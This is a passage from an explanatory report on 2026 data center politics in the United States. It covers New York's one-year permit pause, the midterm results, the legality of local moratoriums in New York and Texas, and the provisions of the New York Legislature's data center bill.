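Environmental groups and the Democratic Party's left support a moratorium most firmly. NY Renews called New York's moratorium a "common-sense step." In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, a moderate and the top Democrat on the House energy committee, later endorsed the idea. Another New Jersey Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, argues that a blanket moratorium would let China win the AI race.

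Building-trades unions, which usually support Democrats, have lobbied for data centers because their members build them. Levy reports that union members often answer residents' complaints at packed council meetings, something company executives rarely do. But in Siena's New York poll, 58 percent of people in union households said the moratorium would be good for the state, compared with 42 percent in other households. Many of New York's union members are teachers, nurses and other public employees, so the result is weak evidence of construction workers' views.

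Democratic governors have been cautious. In May, Hochul called data centers "a local decision for municipalities," two months before she ordered the state's pause. Janet Mills vetoed Maine's moratorium after legislators refused to exempt a redevelopment project in the town of Jay. J.B. Pritzker of Illinois chose to pause tax breaks for data centers and asked legislators for rules on water, energy and non-disclosure agreements.

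### Defeats and ballot measures before November

*New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) says candidates in several states have publicly linked their defeats to their support for data centers. Its examples come from a Utah Senate race involving J. Stuart Adams, the chamber's Republican president; Calvert County, Maryland; and a primary runoff for the Spartanburg County Council in South Carolina. In Utah, a Box Elder County commissioner also lost his primary partly because of the Stratos Project. Data Center Watch adds the qualification "whether or not they were decisive." Losing candidates don't necessarily know why they lost, and they may find it easier to blame one unpopular vote than to admit other weaknesses.

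Primaries are still useful evidence, because voters can reject a candidate without abandoning their party. In Michigan's August primaries, opponents of data centers won races for Congress, the state legislature and attorney general, according to Inside Climate News' *Michigan Voters Just Sent a Resounding Message About Data Centers*. Elena Schlossberg, an activist in Prince William County, Virginia, told Fortune that data centers had led to recalls, resignations and primary defeats there, and that candidates in both parties now had to oppose further expansion.

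Ballot measures test the issue more directly. In April, 66 percent of voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, supported requiring a public vote on large tax increment financing districts (Route Fifty's *Data centers hit the ballot this year* (2026)). These districts use future property tax revenue to help pay for development, including data centers. In June, more than 86 percent of voters in Monterey Park, California, supported a data center ban, according to Inside Towers' *Monterey Park, CA Voters Back Permanent Data Center Ban*.

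In November 2025, Democrats won two seats on Georgia's Public Service Commission, which helps decide what customers pay for electricity. Goldman (2025), in *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win*, credits data centers with helping the party there and in Virginia and New Jersey. But cost overruns at a nuclear plant had also raised Georgia's electricity bills, so some voters may have opposed the incumbents for that reason.

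### The November 2026 results

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3 and took governorships from Republicans in Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa. Many of their candidates had promised to restrict data centers. Campaigns spent more than $380 million on television ads that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one, according to the Associated Press story *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (ABC News, 2026).

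Data Center Watch found that 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation, and those 32 almost certainly include several Republicans. Only 12 supported a ban or moratorium. The Democrat David Crowley, who won in Wisconsin, at first opposed any moratorium but came to support one after his Republican opponent attacked him on the issue.

In Texas, the Democratic candidate for governor, Gina Hinojosa, urged Greg Abbott to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). Abbott had also taken a harder line by ordering an audit of proposed data centers, so neither candidate supported them uncritically. Clayton Tucker, the Democrat who will succeed Miller as agriculture commissioner, told the Associated Press that his promise to fight data centers was critical to his victory.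 He said ranchers everywhere were worried about water. But Democrats did well across Texas that year.

Voters favored the restrictions in 40 of 41 local ballot measures that day, according to a Ballotpedia count cited in Talking Points Memo. The measures ranged from a 180-day moratorium in Maine to a ban in Ohio, although one in Kansas concerned battery storage. These were places where someone had cared enough to get a measure on the ballot, so voters elsewhere may be less hostile.

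In New York, Hochul easily defeated Blakeman (Campbell, Wuthmann and Kim, 2026, *Kathy Hochul re-elected New York governor, defeats Bruce Blakeman*). Her pause on permits probably had little to do with her win, since she already led by 52 to 32 percent in Siena's June poll, three weeks before she issued the order. In the same poll, 77 percent of respondents named the cost of living as one of their two most important issues, and 13 percent named the environment. Data centers were not on the list, though voters may have had them in mind when they worried about electricity bills.

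The June poll also suggests that many Republicans would not change their vote over a moratorium. Forty percent of them thought it would be good for New York, and 79 percent planned to vote for Blakeman. At least 19 percent of Republicans must therefore have been in both groups, which is nearly half of those who liked the moratorium. But some of them may not have known his position on the moratorium, since he announced it that month and more than a third of Republicans had no opinion of him.

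### Did the issue move votes?

The University of Massachusetts researchers argue that the Democratic victories were related to hostility to data centers. The headline of their article says the backlash "helped Democrats win," but the text says only that Republicans' ties to an unpopular industry "may have contributed." Their survey shows that many people opposed data centers in August, but not that this opposition changed anyone's vote. The Associated Press noted that data centers were not among the top issues for most voters, and Democrats often included them in a broader message about affordability.

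An issue can affect an election without being a top concern for most voters, because a small group can decide a close race. To test for this effect, researchers could interview the same people before and after the election and check whether those who turned against data centers switched parties more often than otherwise similar voters. They could also compare how much the vote shifted since the last election in precincts near a proposed data center and in similar precincts farther away. This comparison would work best where the candidates clearly disagreed about data centers. If a candidate lost votes over the issue, the loss should be larger near the site, and larger than the losses of the same party's candidates in other races on the same ballot.

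No such study of the November results appears to have been published by early December. New York would be a good place for one, since Hochul had paused permits and Blakeman opposed a moratorium. Researchers could start with the precincts around Lysander, Tonawanda and Lansing.

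## How far can a town or county go in stopping a project?

A town with zoning power can usually halt new data centers for six months to a year, and it may be able to use that time to write rules that keep them out permanently. Most Texas counties probably can't do either. Local governments generally can't stop a developer who has already built a substantial part of a project under valid permits.

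### What makes a moratorium lawful

Towns and counties get their zoning power from the state. In *Moratorium Nation*, a working paper that surveys all 50 states, Bommarito (2026) counts 13 whose statutes expressly allow moratoriums. New York's zoning laws don't mention them, but its courts allow them. Without a moratorium, developers could rush to get permits while officials were still writing the rules. In 1932 a federal court in Virginia compared adopting rules after such a rush to "locking the stable after the horse is stolen."

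The New York Department of State's *Land Use Moratoria* (2010), a guide for local officials, draws five conditions from court decisions. A moratorium needs a valid public purpose, a fixed end date, and a length that matches the work officials have to do. The town must follow the normal procedure for passing such a law, and the burden should not fall on only a few landowners.

New York courts have upheld moratoriums of six months and of a year, but it is unclear whether they would accept a longer one. A federal court let the Town of Italy keep a moratorium on wind farms for more than two years, partly because the subject was so technical. The Town of Stanford lost in court after its moratorium had lasted more than five years, even though it had adopted a master plan and drafted a zoning ordinance in that time. Huntington also lost, after it extended a ten-month halt on new docks to almost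 three years and made little progress.

Two cases about cell phone antennas show that a moratorium's purpose matters. A court upheld a 90-day moratorium in Harrison, which wanted time to change its zoning. Another court struck down Tarrytown's because officials had acted on public opposition and unsubstantiated fears about health. Opponents of data centers may therefore persuade a board to adopt a moratorium by packing a hearing, but their opposition is a poor legal reason for one. A moratorium based on a noise study or an estimate of peak water demand would be easier to defend.

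Many moratoriums are badly drafted. Bommarito analyzed 348 texts covering data centers, solar and wind farms, and battery storage, and found that 59 percent did not define what they were halting. Only about one in five had the detailed findings that courts expect. These defects may not matter unless a developer sues.

A developer can also argue that a moratorium takes its property without compensation, which the U.S. Constitution forbids. In a 2002 case about a 32-month building halt around Lake Tahoe, the Supreme Court ruled that a temporary halt is not automatically a taking, so courts weigh the circumstances of each case. New York City lost a takings case in 1989 over a five-year moratorium on converting or demolishing single-room housing, but that law also forced owners to keep renting out the rooms. A one-year pause on data centers is much less likely to count as a taking, though a small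 town may not be able to afford to defend it in court.

### Why a pause often comes too late

A developer with a vested right may finish a project under the old rules after the town changes them. To have that right in New York, the developer must have both done substantial construction and spent substantial money before the new law took effect. In the Town of Ellenburg, a landowner spent more than $850,000 on a planned waste incinerator, including the incinerator itself, but had no vested right. The owner had built nothing on the site and could presumably resell the equipment. A data center developer in New York who has only bought land and paid engineers is therefore probably vulnerable to a moratorium.

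Other places protect developers sooner. In Seattle, entering the permit process was enough to exempt two projects from the city's moratorium.

Secrecy also gives developers a head start. Before a town can adopt a moratorium, it has to publish a notice, hold a hearing and, in New York, usually send the proposal to county planners. Courts threw out moratoriums in Greenfield and Oyster Bay because the towns hadn't sent them to the county. These steps take weeks, during which a developer can file an application or start building. Many towns also exempt projects they have already approved, so a moratorium may do more to stop later projects than the one that prompted it.

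### Where the state gives localities less power

About 31 states apply some form of Dillon's Rule, under which a local government has only the powers the state has given it explicitly or by clear implication. Under the opposite principle, home rule, a local government can act unless the state has forbidden it. Many states mix the two, typically giving cities more freedom than counties or townships.

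Virginia and Pennsylvania bar local moratoriums, according to Bommarito. Virginia's Supreme Court voided one in Fairfax County in 1975 because no state law had authorized it. Loudoun County, the world's largest data center market, concluded that it couldn't impose one. Instead, it ended developers' automatic right to build data centers in certain zones, so each new project there needs a special exception from the county.

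In Pennsylvania, a developer now needs the local government's consent before it can get state permits, according to *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a summary by the law firm McGuireWoods. A Pennsylvania town may therefore be able to block a particular data center even if it can't pause data centers in general.

State legislatures can also reduce local control over data centers. West Virginia passed a law doing so in 2025, and New Hampshire's legislature defeated a similar bill in May 2026 (Mural, 2026, *Harvard scholar*).

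### Hood County and Hill County, Texas

In Texas, cities can zone land, but counties generally cannot. Nearly half of the data centers planned in the state would be in unincorporated areas, outside any city, compared with 12 percent of existing ones, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Developers may be going there for cheap land as much as for the lack of rules.

On February 10, 2026, commissioners in Hood County, southwest of Fort Worth, rejected a six-month moratorium by a vote of 3 to 2. At the meeting, the county attorney read a letter from State Senator Paul Bettencourt and State Representative Jared Patterson asking Attorney General Ken Paxton to investigate any county that tried to adopt one. Two weeks later, the commissioners rejected a moratorium again by the same vote. Kevin Andrews, who voted against it, said he wanted to protect the county from lawsuits, according to FOX 4's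 *Hood County once again rejects moratorium on data centers*.

The county then asked Paxton whether it had the authority. His office had not answered by August 11, according to KERA News' *Data center industry contributes thousands to Paxton campaign* (2026). The article also reports that data center executives and political committees had given his political operation at least $448,000, though the donations don't show how he will rule.

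The closest precedent is *Opinion No. AC-0003* (2023), in which the Office of the Attorney General of Texas concluded that a court would probably find a proposed moratorium on solar farms in Franklin County invalid. But the office considered only the county's powers over roads and public health. Hood County residents rely on a different law, which gives certain counties some planning authority. According to the news site Texas Scorecard, the county attorney, the Texas Association of Counties and an outside law firm all thought that this law didn't allow a moratorium either.

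Hood County has still used its planning authority against individual projects. After a local water utility refused to serve a 560-acre data center and power plant, the commissioners rejected the developer's concept plan and adopted rules for data centers. Developers of two projects sued, claiming that their plans counted as approved because the county had missed its deadlines. A judge dismissed the case in July. The ruling set no broad precedent on what counties may do, and the dispute is now on appeal, according to Texas Policy Research's *The Hood County Data Center Lawsuit*.

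Hill County took the risk that Hood County had avoided. On May 12, its commissioners voted 3 to 2 for a one-year moratorium in unincorporated areas, even though the county attorney, David Holmes, had told them he didn't think it was legal. He called the attorney general's solar opinion "very analogous," Lakelander (2026) reports.

On May 27 the developer RCM Hill sued in federal court for $100 million, or about $2,900 for each of the county's 35,000 residents. The company said it had spent 16 months and nearly $1 million on a 1,235 MW project and had contracts to buy more than $80 million of land, according to KERA News' *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026). RCM Hill also argued that the moratorium would keep it out of Batch Zero, the first group of large projects the Texas grid operator planned to study together. If so, a one-year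 pause could have delayed the project by more than a year.

The commissioners unanimously rescinded the moratorium on June 4, 23 days after adopting it, and replaced it with a checklist of requirements for developers. RCM Hill later dropped the suit, and the county agreed to pay $100,000 toward its legal fees, according to local television station KXXV. The settlement left open whether a Texas county can impose a moratorium.

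County Judge Shane Brassell, who heads the county's government, still considers the moratorium a success. He told Goldenstein (2026) that some of the less desirable projects had left the county and that officials had gained time to write the checklist. The lawsuit also discouraged Tom Green County, in West Texas, which dropped its plans for a moratorium. But Austin County, west of Houston, adopted one in July, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation.

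### San Marcos

San Marcos, between Austin and San Antonio, has the zoning power that Hill County lacked. On June 16 its council voted 4 to 3 to define data centers in the zoning code and allow them nowhere in the city. The ban has no end date, though some coverage calls it a moratorium. It was the first by a Texas city, according to *San Marcos becomes the first Texas city to ban data centers* (Ma, 2026). Harlingen, near the Mexican border, had already adopted a 120-day moratorium in May.

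Bettencourt told Ma that he planned to challenge the ban. He argues that it violates a 2025 law limiting moratoriums on some kinds of development to 180 days, and a 2023 law, nicknamed the "Death Star," that stops cities from contradicting state law. Land-use experts told Ma that the 180-day limit doesn't apply because the city changed its zoning rather than issuing a moratorium. The 2023 law is a more serious threat to the ban, since it is still unclear which local rules it forbids. No one appears to have sued over the ban.

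The ban had little immediate effect because no one was proposing a data center inside the city. Developers had proposed at least two just outside, in Hays County, where the city's zoning doesn't apply. The county commissioners passed a nonbinding resolution calling for a pause.

Two smaller Texas cities chose restrictions they hope will be harder to challenge. Lockhart limited data centers to heavy industrial land, which it has in only two areas. Kerrville restricts where data centers can go and requires developers to disclose their cooling systems and water use.

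### Other ways to stop or shape a project

If current zoning doesn't allow a data center, a council can refuse to change it. The San Marcos council did this in February, voting 5 to 2 against land-use changes for a $1.5 billion campus with five buildings of about 76 MW each, The Austin Chronicle reports. Courts usually defer to such decisions, but a developer can still sue. Developers have challenged zoning decisions in Saline Township, Michigan, and Chatham County, North Carolina. A $16 billion data center is now under construction in Saline.

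Setback and noise rules allow data centers but keep them away from homes. In July, El Paso required new data centers to be at least 300 feet from residential neighborhoods and to limit their noise. Forney, near Dallas, requires 1,000 feet. Noise from a small source in the open sounds roughly half as loud at 1,000 feet as at 300, though noise from a large campus fades more slowly.

A utility can also refuse to supply water. In April the Ypsilanti Community Utilities Authority in Michigan halted new water and sewer service to data centers for a year. This blocked a project by the University of Michigan and Los Alamos National Laboratory, according to Mural.

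Voters in some states can permanently ban data centers. Monterey Park, California, adopted a 45-day moratorium in January and in March extended it to January 2027, according to *California Moratoria* (2026). The moratorium was still in effect when voters approved a permanent ban in June.

Port Washington, Wisconsin, has a narrower measure, which now requires a public vote on large tax increment financing districts. Residents can deny a developer that subsidy, but a developer who doesn't need it could still build.

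### What happens when a moratorium ends

The table shows what followed the moratoriums in seven places. It draws on Goldenstein's account of Hill County and three state inventories from spring 2026: *New York Moratoria* (2026), *Georgia Moratoria* and *Missouri Moratoria* (2026).

| Place | Original length | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dryden, New York | 18 months from July 2024 | Permanent zoning that appears to ban data centers |
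| Social Circle, Georgia | 90 days from September 2025 | A 90-day extension, then a permanent ordinance |
| St. Charles, Missouri | 1 year from August 2025 | Replaced before the year was over |
| Polk County, Georgia | 60 days from March 2026 | Extended |
| Roswell, Georgia | 90 days from January 2026 | Expired |
| Peculiar, Missouri | 100 days from August 2024 | Expired |
| Hill County, Texas | 1 year from May 2026 | Rescinded after 23 days, replaced by a checklist |

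These examples are too few to show which outcome is most common. A moratorium that expired did not necessarily fail, because the developer may have left or the town may have changed its rules separately.

### What New York towns can add to the state's pause

A town can apply its own moratorium to data centers below the governor's 50 MW threshold, or make it last longer than the state's one-year pause.

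In Lysander, the state's pause could outlast the town's six-month moratorium, which was due to expire around November unless the board extended it. The 300 MW project there is large enough for the governor's order to cover it into July 2027 if it still needs state permits.

East Fishkill's three-year moratorium would last about two years longer than the governor's order, but it is three times as long as the one-year moratoriums that New York courts have clearly accepted. The 18-month moratorium that Brookhaven was considering would also be longer than a year. A town might be safer adopting a one-year moratorium and extending it only if it can show progress on new rules.

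In Orangeburg, developers have proposed a cluster of data centers of 20 to 50 MW, which the governor's order doesn't cover. In July the local planning board required an environmental impact statement for one of them, and Food & Water Watch says this has paused the project indefinitely. A local board can therefore delay a project for a long time without a moratorium, though the developer can proceed if it completes the study and wins approval.

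By about July, at least 20 New York communities had active moratoriums, according to the law firm Cuddy & Feder. *New York Moratoria* had found none in force in April, although it may have missed some. Cuddy & Feder, whose post favors data centers, argues that few of these towns are doing any real planning and that their moratoriums might not survive in court. The post doesn't name the towns or describe their work, so the criticism is hard to check.

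Two neighboring Finger Lakes towns show how much a town's decisions can matter. Dryden used its moratorium to write zoning that appears to keep data centers out. Lansing proposed a one-year moratorium in 2025 but withdrew it. Its zoning board later decided that TeraWulf's data center was a permitted use under the existing rules, and local groups have sued to overturn that decision.

Lansing's residents could not have used a ballot measure like Monterey Park's to force the town to adopt the moratorium. In *Referendum not available in NYS on land use planning matters*, the lawyer Helen Holden Slottje explains that New York voters can't make a town board pass a land-use law by referendum. They have to persuade the board or elect a new one.

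## What did the New York Legislature vote for, and how did the bill pass?

The bill the New York Legislature passed on June 4, 2026 would stop DEC, the state's environmental agency, from approving large data centers for a year. That pause takes up about ten lines of the bill's 11 pages. Most of the rest would permanently change what data centers pay for electricity and water, where they get their power, and what they owe construction workers and the towns around them.

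### From three years to one

Food & Water Watch began drafting a moratorium with State Senator Liz Krueger in December 2025, which became a bill for a three-year halt (S9144/A10141). The three-year version never reached a vote. In the last week of the session, Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblymember Didi Barrett introduced a one-year version as part of a larger package. Assembly Speaker Carl Heastie described it as a compromise with advocates who had wanted three years, according to *New York eyes nation-first moratorium on data centers* (King, 2026).

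Much of the package came from at least four earlier bills by Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's technology committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New York Assembly Approves One Year Pause on Large Data Centers*. But legislators had little time to study the combined text. Gonzalez and Barrett introduced it on Monday, June 1, and both houses passed it that Thursday, the last scheduled day of the session. The Senate voted on the Assembly's bill, A11560, in place of its own identical S10642, so coverage uses both numbers.

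Gonzalez does not seem to have negotiated the bill with Governor Hochul. When a Republican senator asked her about this twice, Gonzalez replied that she had worked with her colleagues, the Senate's leaders and the Assembly. She added that governors usually negotiate changes after a bill passes.

### The votes

The Assembly passed the bill 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). Best Law Firms reports a Senate vote of 44 to 16, but TechInformed and PolicyRisk's bill tracker, *Enacts the responsible data center development act* (2026), report 43 to 17.

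The Senate's transcript, *The Stenographic Record* (New York State Senate, 2026), supports a vote count of 44 to 16. The secretary first read Senator Pamela Helming's name among the no votes, then corrected her vote to a yes and announced the total. Counting Helming as a no would give 43 to 17, so the other figure may come from the uncorrected list. A senator could also have changed a vote after the announcement.

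The transcript doesn't give senators' parties, but just before this vote all 22 Republicans present had opposed an elections bill. Comparing the two lists shows how each party voted on data centers:

| Senate vote | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 37 | 1 |
| Republicans | 7 | 15 |
| Total | 44 | 16 |

Newsday reported that both houses voted largely along party lines. In the Senate, Democrats voted together more than Republicans, almost a third of whom supported the bill. In the Assembly, at least one Republican, Anil Beephan Jr., cosponsored it. An even larger share of Republican voters were in favor in the Siena poll later that month.

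### Who wanted it, and who tried to stop it

Environmental groups did much of the organized lobbying for the bill. Gonzalez thanked Food & Water Watch in her announcement, *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium* (New York State Senate, 2026), and reported more than 60 memos of support. Like many of the senators who spoke, the law group Earthjustice emphasized household energy bills in *NYS Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium*.

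Local disputes also influenced the debate. Senator Jeremy Zellner said that hundreds of residents had packed a meeting about the Tonawanda project the day before. Senator Rachel May, who represents Lysander, said that residents there had won their six-month town moratorium and were now "desperately calling for the state to step in." She argued that a town of 23,000 could not be expected to work out where 300 MW of power would come from. Gustavo Rivera, a Democrat from the Bronx, told Republicans who opposed the bill that developers would build in their districts, not his.

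The building trades unions opposed the bill. Mario Mattera, a Long Island Republican and union member, told the Senate that union leaders had called and asked him to raise their objections. They feared losing jobs and expected legislators to extend the pause beyond the year. Gonzalez replied that she had spoken with the building and pipe trades, and that Senate leaders had been in touch with Gary LaBarbera, the building trades' president. She acknowledged that the unions opposed the bill, "as they would any construction moratorium."

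The bill's sponsor and a senator who opposed the bill both said the unions were against it, though their accounts are secondhand. The unions failed to stop the bill but probably helped change it. Gonzalez said the bill included labor standards because the building trades had been involved, and that the sponsors had cut the pause from three years to one in response to opposition.

### What the pause would cover

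The *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) bars DEC for one year from issuing any "permit, certificate, registration, license, or other form of approval" to a large data center, defined as one with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. Buildings on the same site count together if they have the same owner, so a developer couldn't avoid the pause by splitting a 30 MW project into two 15 MW buildings.

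The definition covers computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting in general, without mentioning artificial intelligence, so it probably includes cryptocurrency mines. It excludes research facilities that a public research institution owns or controls. It also excludes any data center that takes no electricity, gas or water from a utility or municipality, has not asked for any, and has not caused a utility any expense. Few large sites are likely to meet all three conditions.

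Few of the projects waiting for a grid connection would fall below the 20 MW threshold. Gonzalez cited 28 large data centers in the state's queue with a total demand of 9,682 MW, an average of about 346 MW each. The threshold matters more for places like Orangeburg, where the proposed data centers are smaller.

Under the bill, DEC could still renew, modify or reissue an approval it had already granted, and the pause would not apply to a large data center that had begun construction by the day the bill took effect. Gonzalez told senators, more simply, that a project with its DEC permits could proceed and one without them would have to wait. The exemptions are broader than that for a project that has started building but still needs another permit. They are narrower for a project that has some of its permits but hasn't broken ground, which could keep or modify those permits but not get new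 ones.

The bill doesn't define when construction begins, so a developer who had cleared land or poured one foundation might argue that the project was exempt. The exemption depends on when the bill takes effect, not when it passed, so developers have had more time to start building while it has remained unsigned. But many would need DEC permits first, and the governor's order has blocked new permits for the largest projects since July.

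DEC could keep reviewing applications during the pause, since the bill only bars it from issuing approvals. So the year-long pause might delay many developers by less than a year. Gonzalez said projects typically spend two to five years in the grid operator's queue, and that process would continue.

### What the pause would leave alone

The bill's pause applies only to DEC, so a town board could still approve a site plan, change its zoning or reject a project. Local development agencies could still negotiate tax breaks. Mattera told the Senate that the bill "supersedes all local laws," but nothing in its text does that.

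George Borrello, a Republican with a proposed data center in his district, made a better argument about local control. A town that wanted a data center would have to wait along with the towns that didn't, because a project needs both local and state approval. Towns could still refuse a data center under the bill, but they would temporarily lose much of their power to approve one.

The bill also would not stop the grid operator from studying new connections or a utility from building them. A separately owned power plant next to a data center may be able to get its own DEC permits, since the definition combines only facilities with a common owner. Greenberg Traurig tells developers in *New York Legislature Passes Data Center Moratorium; Bill Awaits Governor's Approval* that the measure is "not a blanket freeze."

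### A hearing before any permit

The operator of a large data center would have to hold a public hearing in the host community at least three months before DEC issued any approval. Residents would get at least 30 days' notice, which would include the project's location, its expected energy and water use, its effects on the energy system and wastewater, and the tax breaks or other incentives it had received or was seeking. The operator would pay for the hearing, including the state agencies' costs.

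The bill's notice requirement responds to the complaint that residents learn about projects too late. A hearing notice would have to come at least four months before the state permit, whereas Miklian found that residents typically had 12 days' notice of a local hearing or vote. But because the deadline depends on the state permit, the town might already have approved the project by then. The bill also doesn't expressly require the notice to name the company behind the project or say how much water the project would use on the hottest day, though DEC and the PSC, the state's utility regulator, could add such requirements.

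The hearing rule has no end date, and the exemptions from the pause don't apply to it. Under a literal reading, a project that had started construction would be exempt from the pause but would still need a hearing before its next DEC approval. A court might limit the rule to new projects, because the text refers to the place where a "proposed" data center will be built.

Developers could hold their hearings during the one-year pause. A developer that wanted a permit as soon as the pause ended would have to publish its notice by about the eighth month.

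### A report that could arrive after the pause ends

DEC would also have to prepare a statewide environmental report with help from several other agencies and the grid operator. The report would list every data center's size, location, power demand, electricity sources and any electricity discounts. It would also state how much water data centers withdraw, how much they return and at what temperature. DEC would have to measure noise at regular intervals from each property line out to half a mile, and study the effects on disadvantaged communities and Indigenous nations within ten miles.

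Much of this information is missing now, including reliable noise measurements and the water use of most individual sites. The report would also show how much public money data centers have received, and it would recommend new laws and regulations.

Supporters presented the pause as time to gather this information, but the bill doesn't ensure that the report would be ready before permits resumed. The pause would last 12 months, while DEC would have up to 18 months to publish the final report. Both periods would start on the day the bill became law, because its last section reads "This act shall take effect immediately."

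DEC might not publish even the draft until after the pause ends. It would have to accept public comments on the draft for at least 120 days and hold hearings in at least five of nine regions. If DEC took the full 18 months, it could publish the draft as late as the 14th month. To finish within a year, it would have to publish the draft by about the eighth month and revise it almost immediately after the comment period closed.

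If Hochul signed the bill in mid-December 2026, DEC could issue permits again in mid-December 2027, but the report might not appear until mid-June 2028. If the 2028 session ended in early June, as the 2026 session did, it would be over before the report arrived, and new laws based on the report might have to wait until 2029.

Before the vote, Borrello asked how the state could pause for a year and wait a year and a half for answers. Helming asked what would happen if the agencies missed even the 18-month deadline. Gonzalez agreed that the schedule was aggressive and said it would be up to legislators to hold the agencies to it. The bill has no penalty for a late report and no automatic extension of the pause.

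DEC could publish early, and the draft alone might be useful. But the bill doesn't require DEC to wait for the report before issuing permits, or to use the findings when it reviews a particular project.

### Rules for data centers of different sizes

The bill's permanent rules apply to more data centers than the pause does. The table shows the thresholds and dates in the bill's text, some of which differ from those in summaries. For example, Gonzalez's announcement gives the threshold for the efficiency goals as 5 MW, but the text sets it at 1 MW.

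| Provision | Minimum peak demand | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Pause on DEC approvals | 20 MW | One year from the day the bill becomes law |
| Public hearing | 20 MW | At least three months before any DEC approval |
| Separate electricity, gas and water charges | 20 MW | Fully in place by June 1, 2030 |
| Host-community program | 20 MW, new or added | PSC begins work within 90 days |
| Renewable electricity | 5 MW | One-third from 2030, two-thirds from 2035, 90 percent from 2040 |
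| Construction labor standards | 5 MW | Immediately |
| Efficiency goals | 1 MW | State sets goals within a year |

A 10 MW data center could therefore get its permits during the pause but would have to meet the labor and renewable energy rules. A 3 MW one would have to meet only the efficiency goals.

### Electricity and water charges

Utilities would have to put large data centers in a separate customer class and charge that class the full cost of serving it, including grid upgrades and the utility's profit on them. In the invented example of an upgrade costing $30 million a year, the data center would pay the full amount, including the fifth that households would otherwise pay. Water systems would have to do the same for pipes and treatment plants.

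The bill also addresses wholesale prices, which most large-load tariffs don't. The PSC would have to estimate how much large data centers had raised the price of electricity since the bill took effect, and make them pay the difference. It would update this charge every year.

This could protect households from the kind of cost increase PJM's customers have had, but the charge would be hard to calculate. The PSC would have to decide what electricity would have cost without the data centers, and economists' estimates of that vary widely. The text gives no formula. It also includes transmission fees, which federal regulators set, so the PSC might be able to change only how New York utilities divide those fees among their customers.

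The bill also allows, but does not require, state regulators to make a data center provide insurance, a bond or another financial guarantee. Some other states have set a minimum contract length or monthly payment. The bill does neither, but the PSC could add such terms when it approves the new rates.

The new charges might also come late. The PSC could not approve a utility's next rate change unless it included them, but they would not have to be fully in place until June 2030. Gonzalez told senators that companies would be paying for new infrastructure by the end of the one-year pause, but the bill's text doesn't guarantee that. If the pause ended in December 2027, almost two and a half years could pass before the deadline. Construction takes time, so few of the newly permitted data centers would be running for that whole period.

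### Renewable energy and efficiency

Starting in 2030, every data center with a peak load of at least 5 MW would have to get a third of its electricity from renewable sources, either by contract or by generating it on site. The share would rise to two-thirds in 2035 and 90 percent in 2040, and an independent reviewer would check compliance each year. A 100 MW data center running constantly uses 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, so it would need 292,000 from renewable sources at first and about 788,000 starting in 2040.

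Existing data centers would have to meet these targets too. A separate rule, with no start date, would require data centers to generate as much renewable energy on site as is "technologically, environmentally, and practically feasible." That wording leaves much for the PSC to interpret. A data center on a small city lot, for example, may have room to generate very little.

Senator Bill Weber, a Republican, objected that the targets would exclude nuclear power, although New York's climate law calls for emissions-free electricity by 2040, which need not be renewable. Gonzalez answered that a data center could get the rest of its power from any source, including fossil fuels. That answers the objection better for 2030, when the rest would be two-thirds of its power, than for 2040, when it would be a tenth. A developer planning to run a data center mainly on nuclear power would have to change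 its plans or buy renewable energy as well.

The efficiency goals, which would include reusing waste heat, would apply to data centers as small as 1 MW. State agencies and the grid operator would set the goals within a year and update them annually. Data centers already operating would have two years to comply, but the bill doesn't make clear when the two years would begin. It also specifies no penalty for missing the goals.

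### Host communities and construction workers

A new large data center, or an existing one adding at least 20 MW, would have to pay for improvements in its host community. The money could buy heat pumps, solar panels and batteries for residents, or fund broadband, drinking-water systems and noise reduction. Communities could state their preferences, and low- and moderate-income households would have priority. The data center would also have to pay for the measures needed to fully prevent certain harms to local water, such as shortages and strain on sewage treatment.

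The bill sets no dollar amount. The PSC would decide how much each data center owed, based partly on its expected electricity and water use, so neither towns nor developers can tell yet how valuable or expensive the program would be. The Long Island Power Authority would run an equivalent program in its territory.

A host community is the city, town or village where the data center would be. People just across the boundary might get the noise without the benefits. The Tonawanda Seneca Nation, whose reservation borders the STAMP industrial site, would be in the area that DEC's report must study, but the definition of a host community doesn't include it.

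The labor standards would apply to anyone building a data center of at least 5 MW or expanding one to that size. Developers would have to pay prevailing wages, the local rates the state sets for public construction, unless they had signed a project labor agreement with the building trades, which covers wages and conditions before hiring begins. They would also have to use apprentices or other trainees and buy iron and steel made in the United States. These standards would favor union labor on projects that went ahead but could not make up for work lost if the bill drove developers away.

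### The provisions that would outlast the pause

The moratorium is the only major provision that would expire. Alliance for a Green Economy, an advocacy group that supports the bill, describes the pause as a way to allow time for studies and distinguishes it from the protections in the rest of the bill (*New York Lawmakers Pass Sweeping Data Center Moratorium*). Senate Majority Leader Andrea Stewart-Cousins also did not present the bill as a way to keep data centers out. "We don't think data centers are going to go away," she told WAMC (*Legislature OKs moratorium on new, large data centers*, 2026).

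For people who want no new data centers, the permanent rules are a mixed result. They would make data centers more expensive to build and run, and some developers might choose another state. But a developer that met the requirements could still build, and could argue that it was paying its own costs and helping the town.

Developers also have reason to pay more attention to the permanent rules than to the one-year pause. A project already waiting several years for a grid connection might lose little time to the pause, but the electricity charges and renewable energy targets would affect its costs for as long as it operated. The permanent rules would also apply to companies that the pause wouldn't cover. Rudin and Shparber (2026), in *New York Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium, Awaiting Governor's Signature*, warn their law firm's clients that the bill would put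 separate obligations on existing and expanding data centers.

The unions feared that the one-year pause would turn into several years. That is possible, but it would take another law, because the pause would end automatically after a year. The permanent rules would stay in force unless the Legislature repealed them.

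## What did the governor order instead, and what became of the bill?

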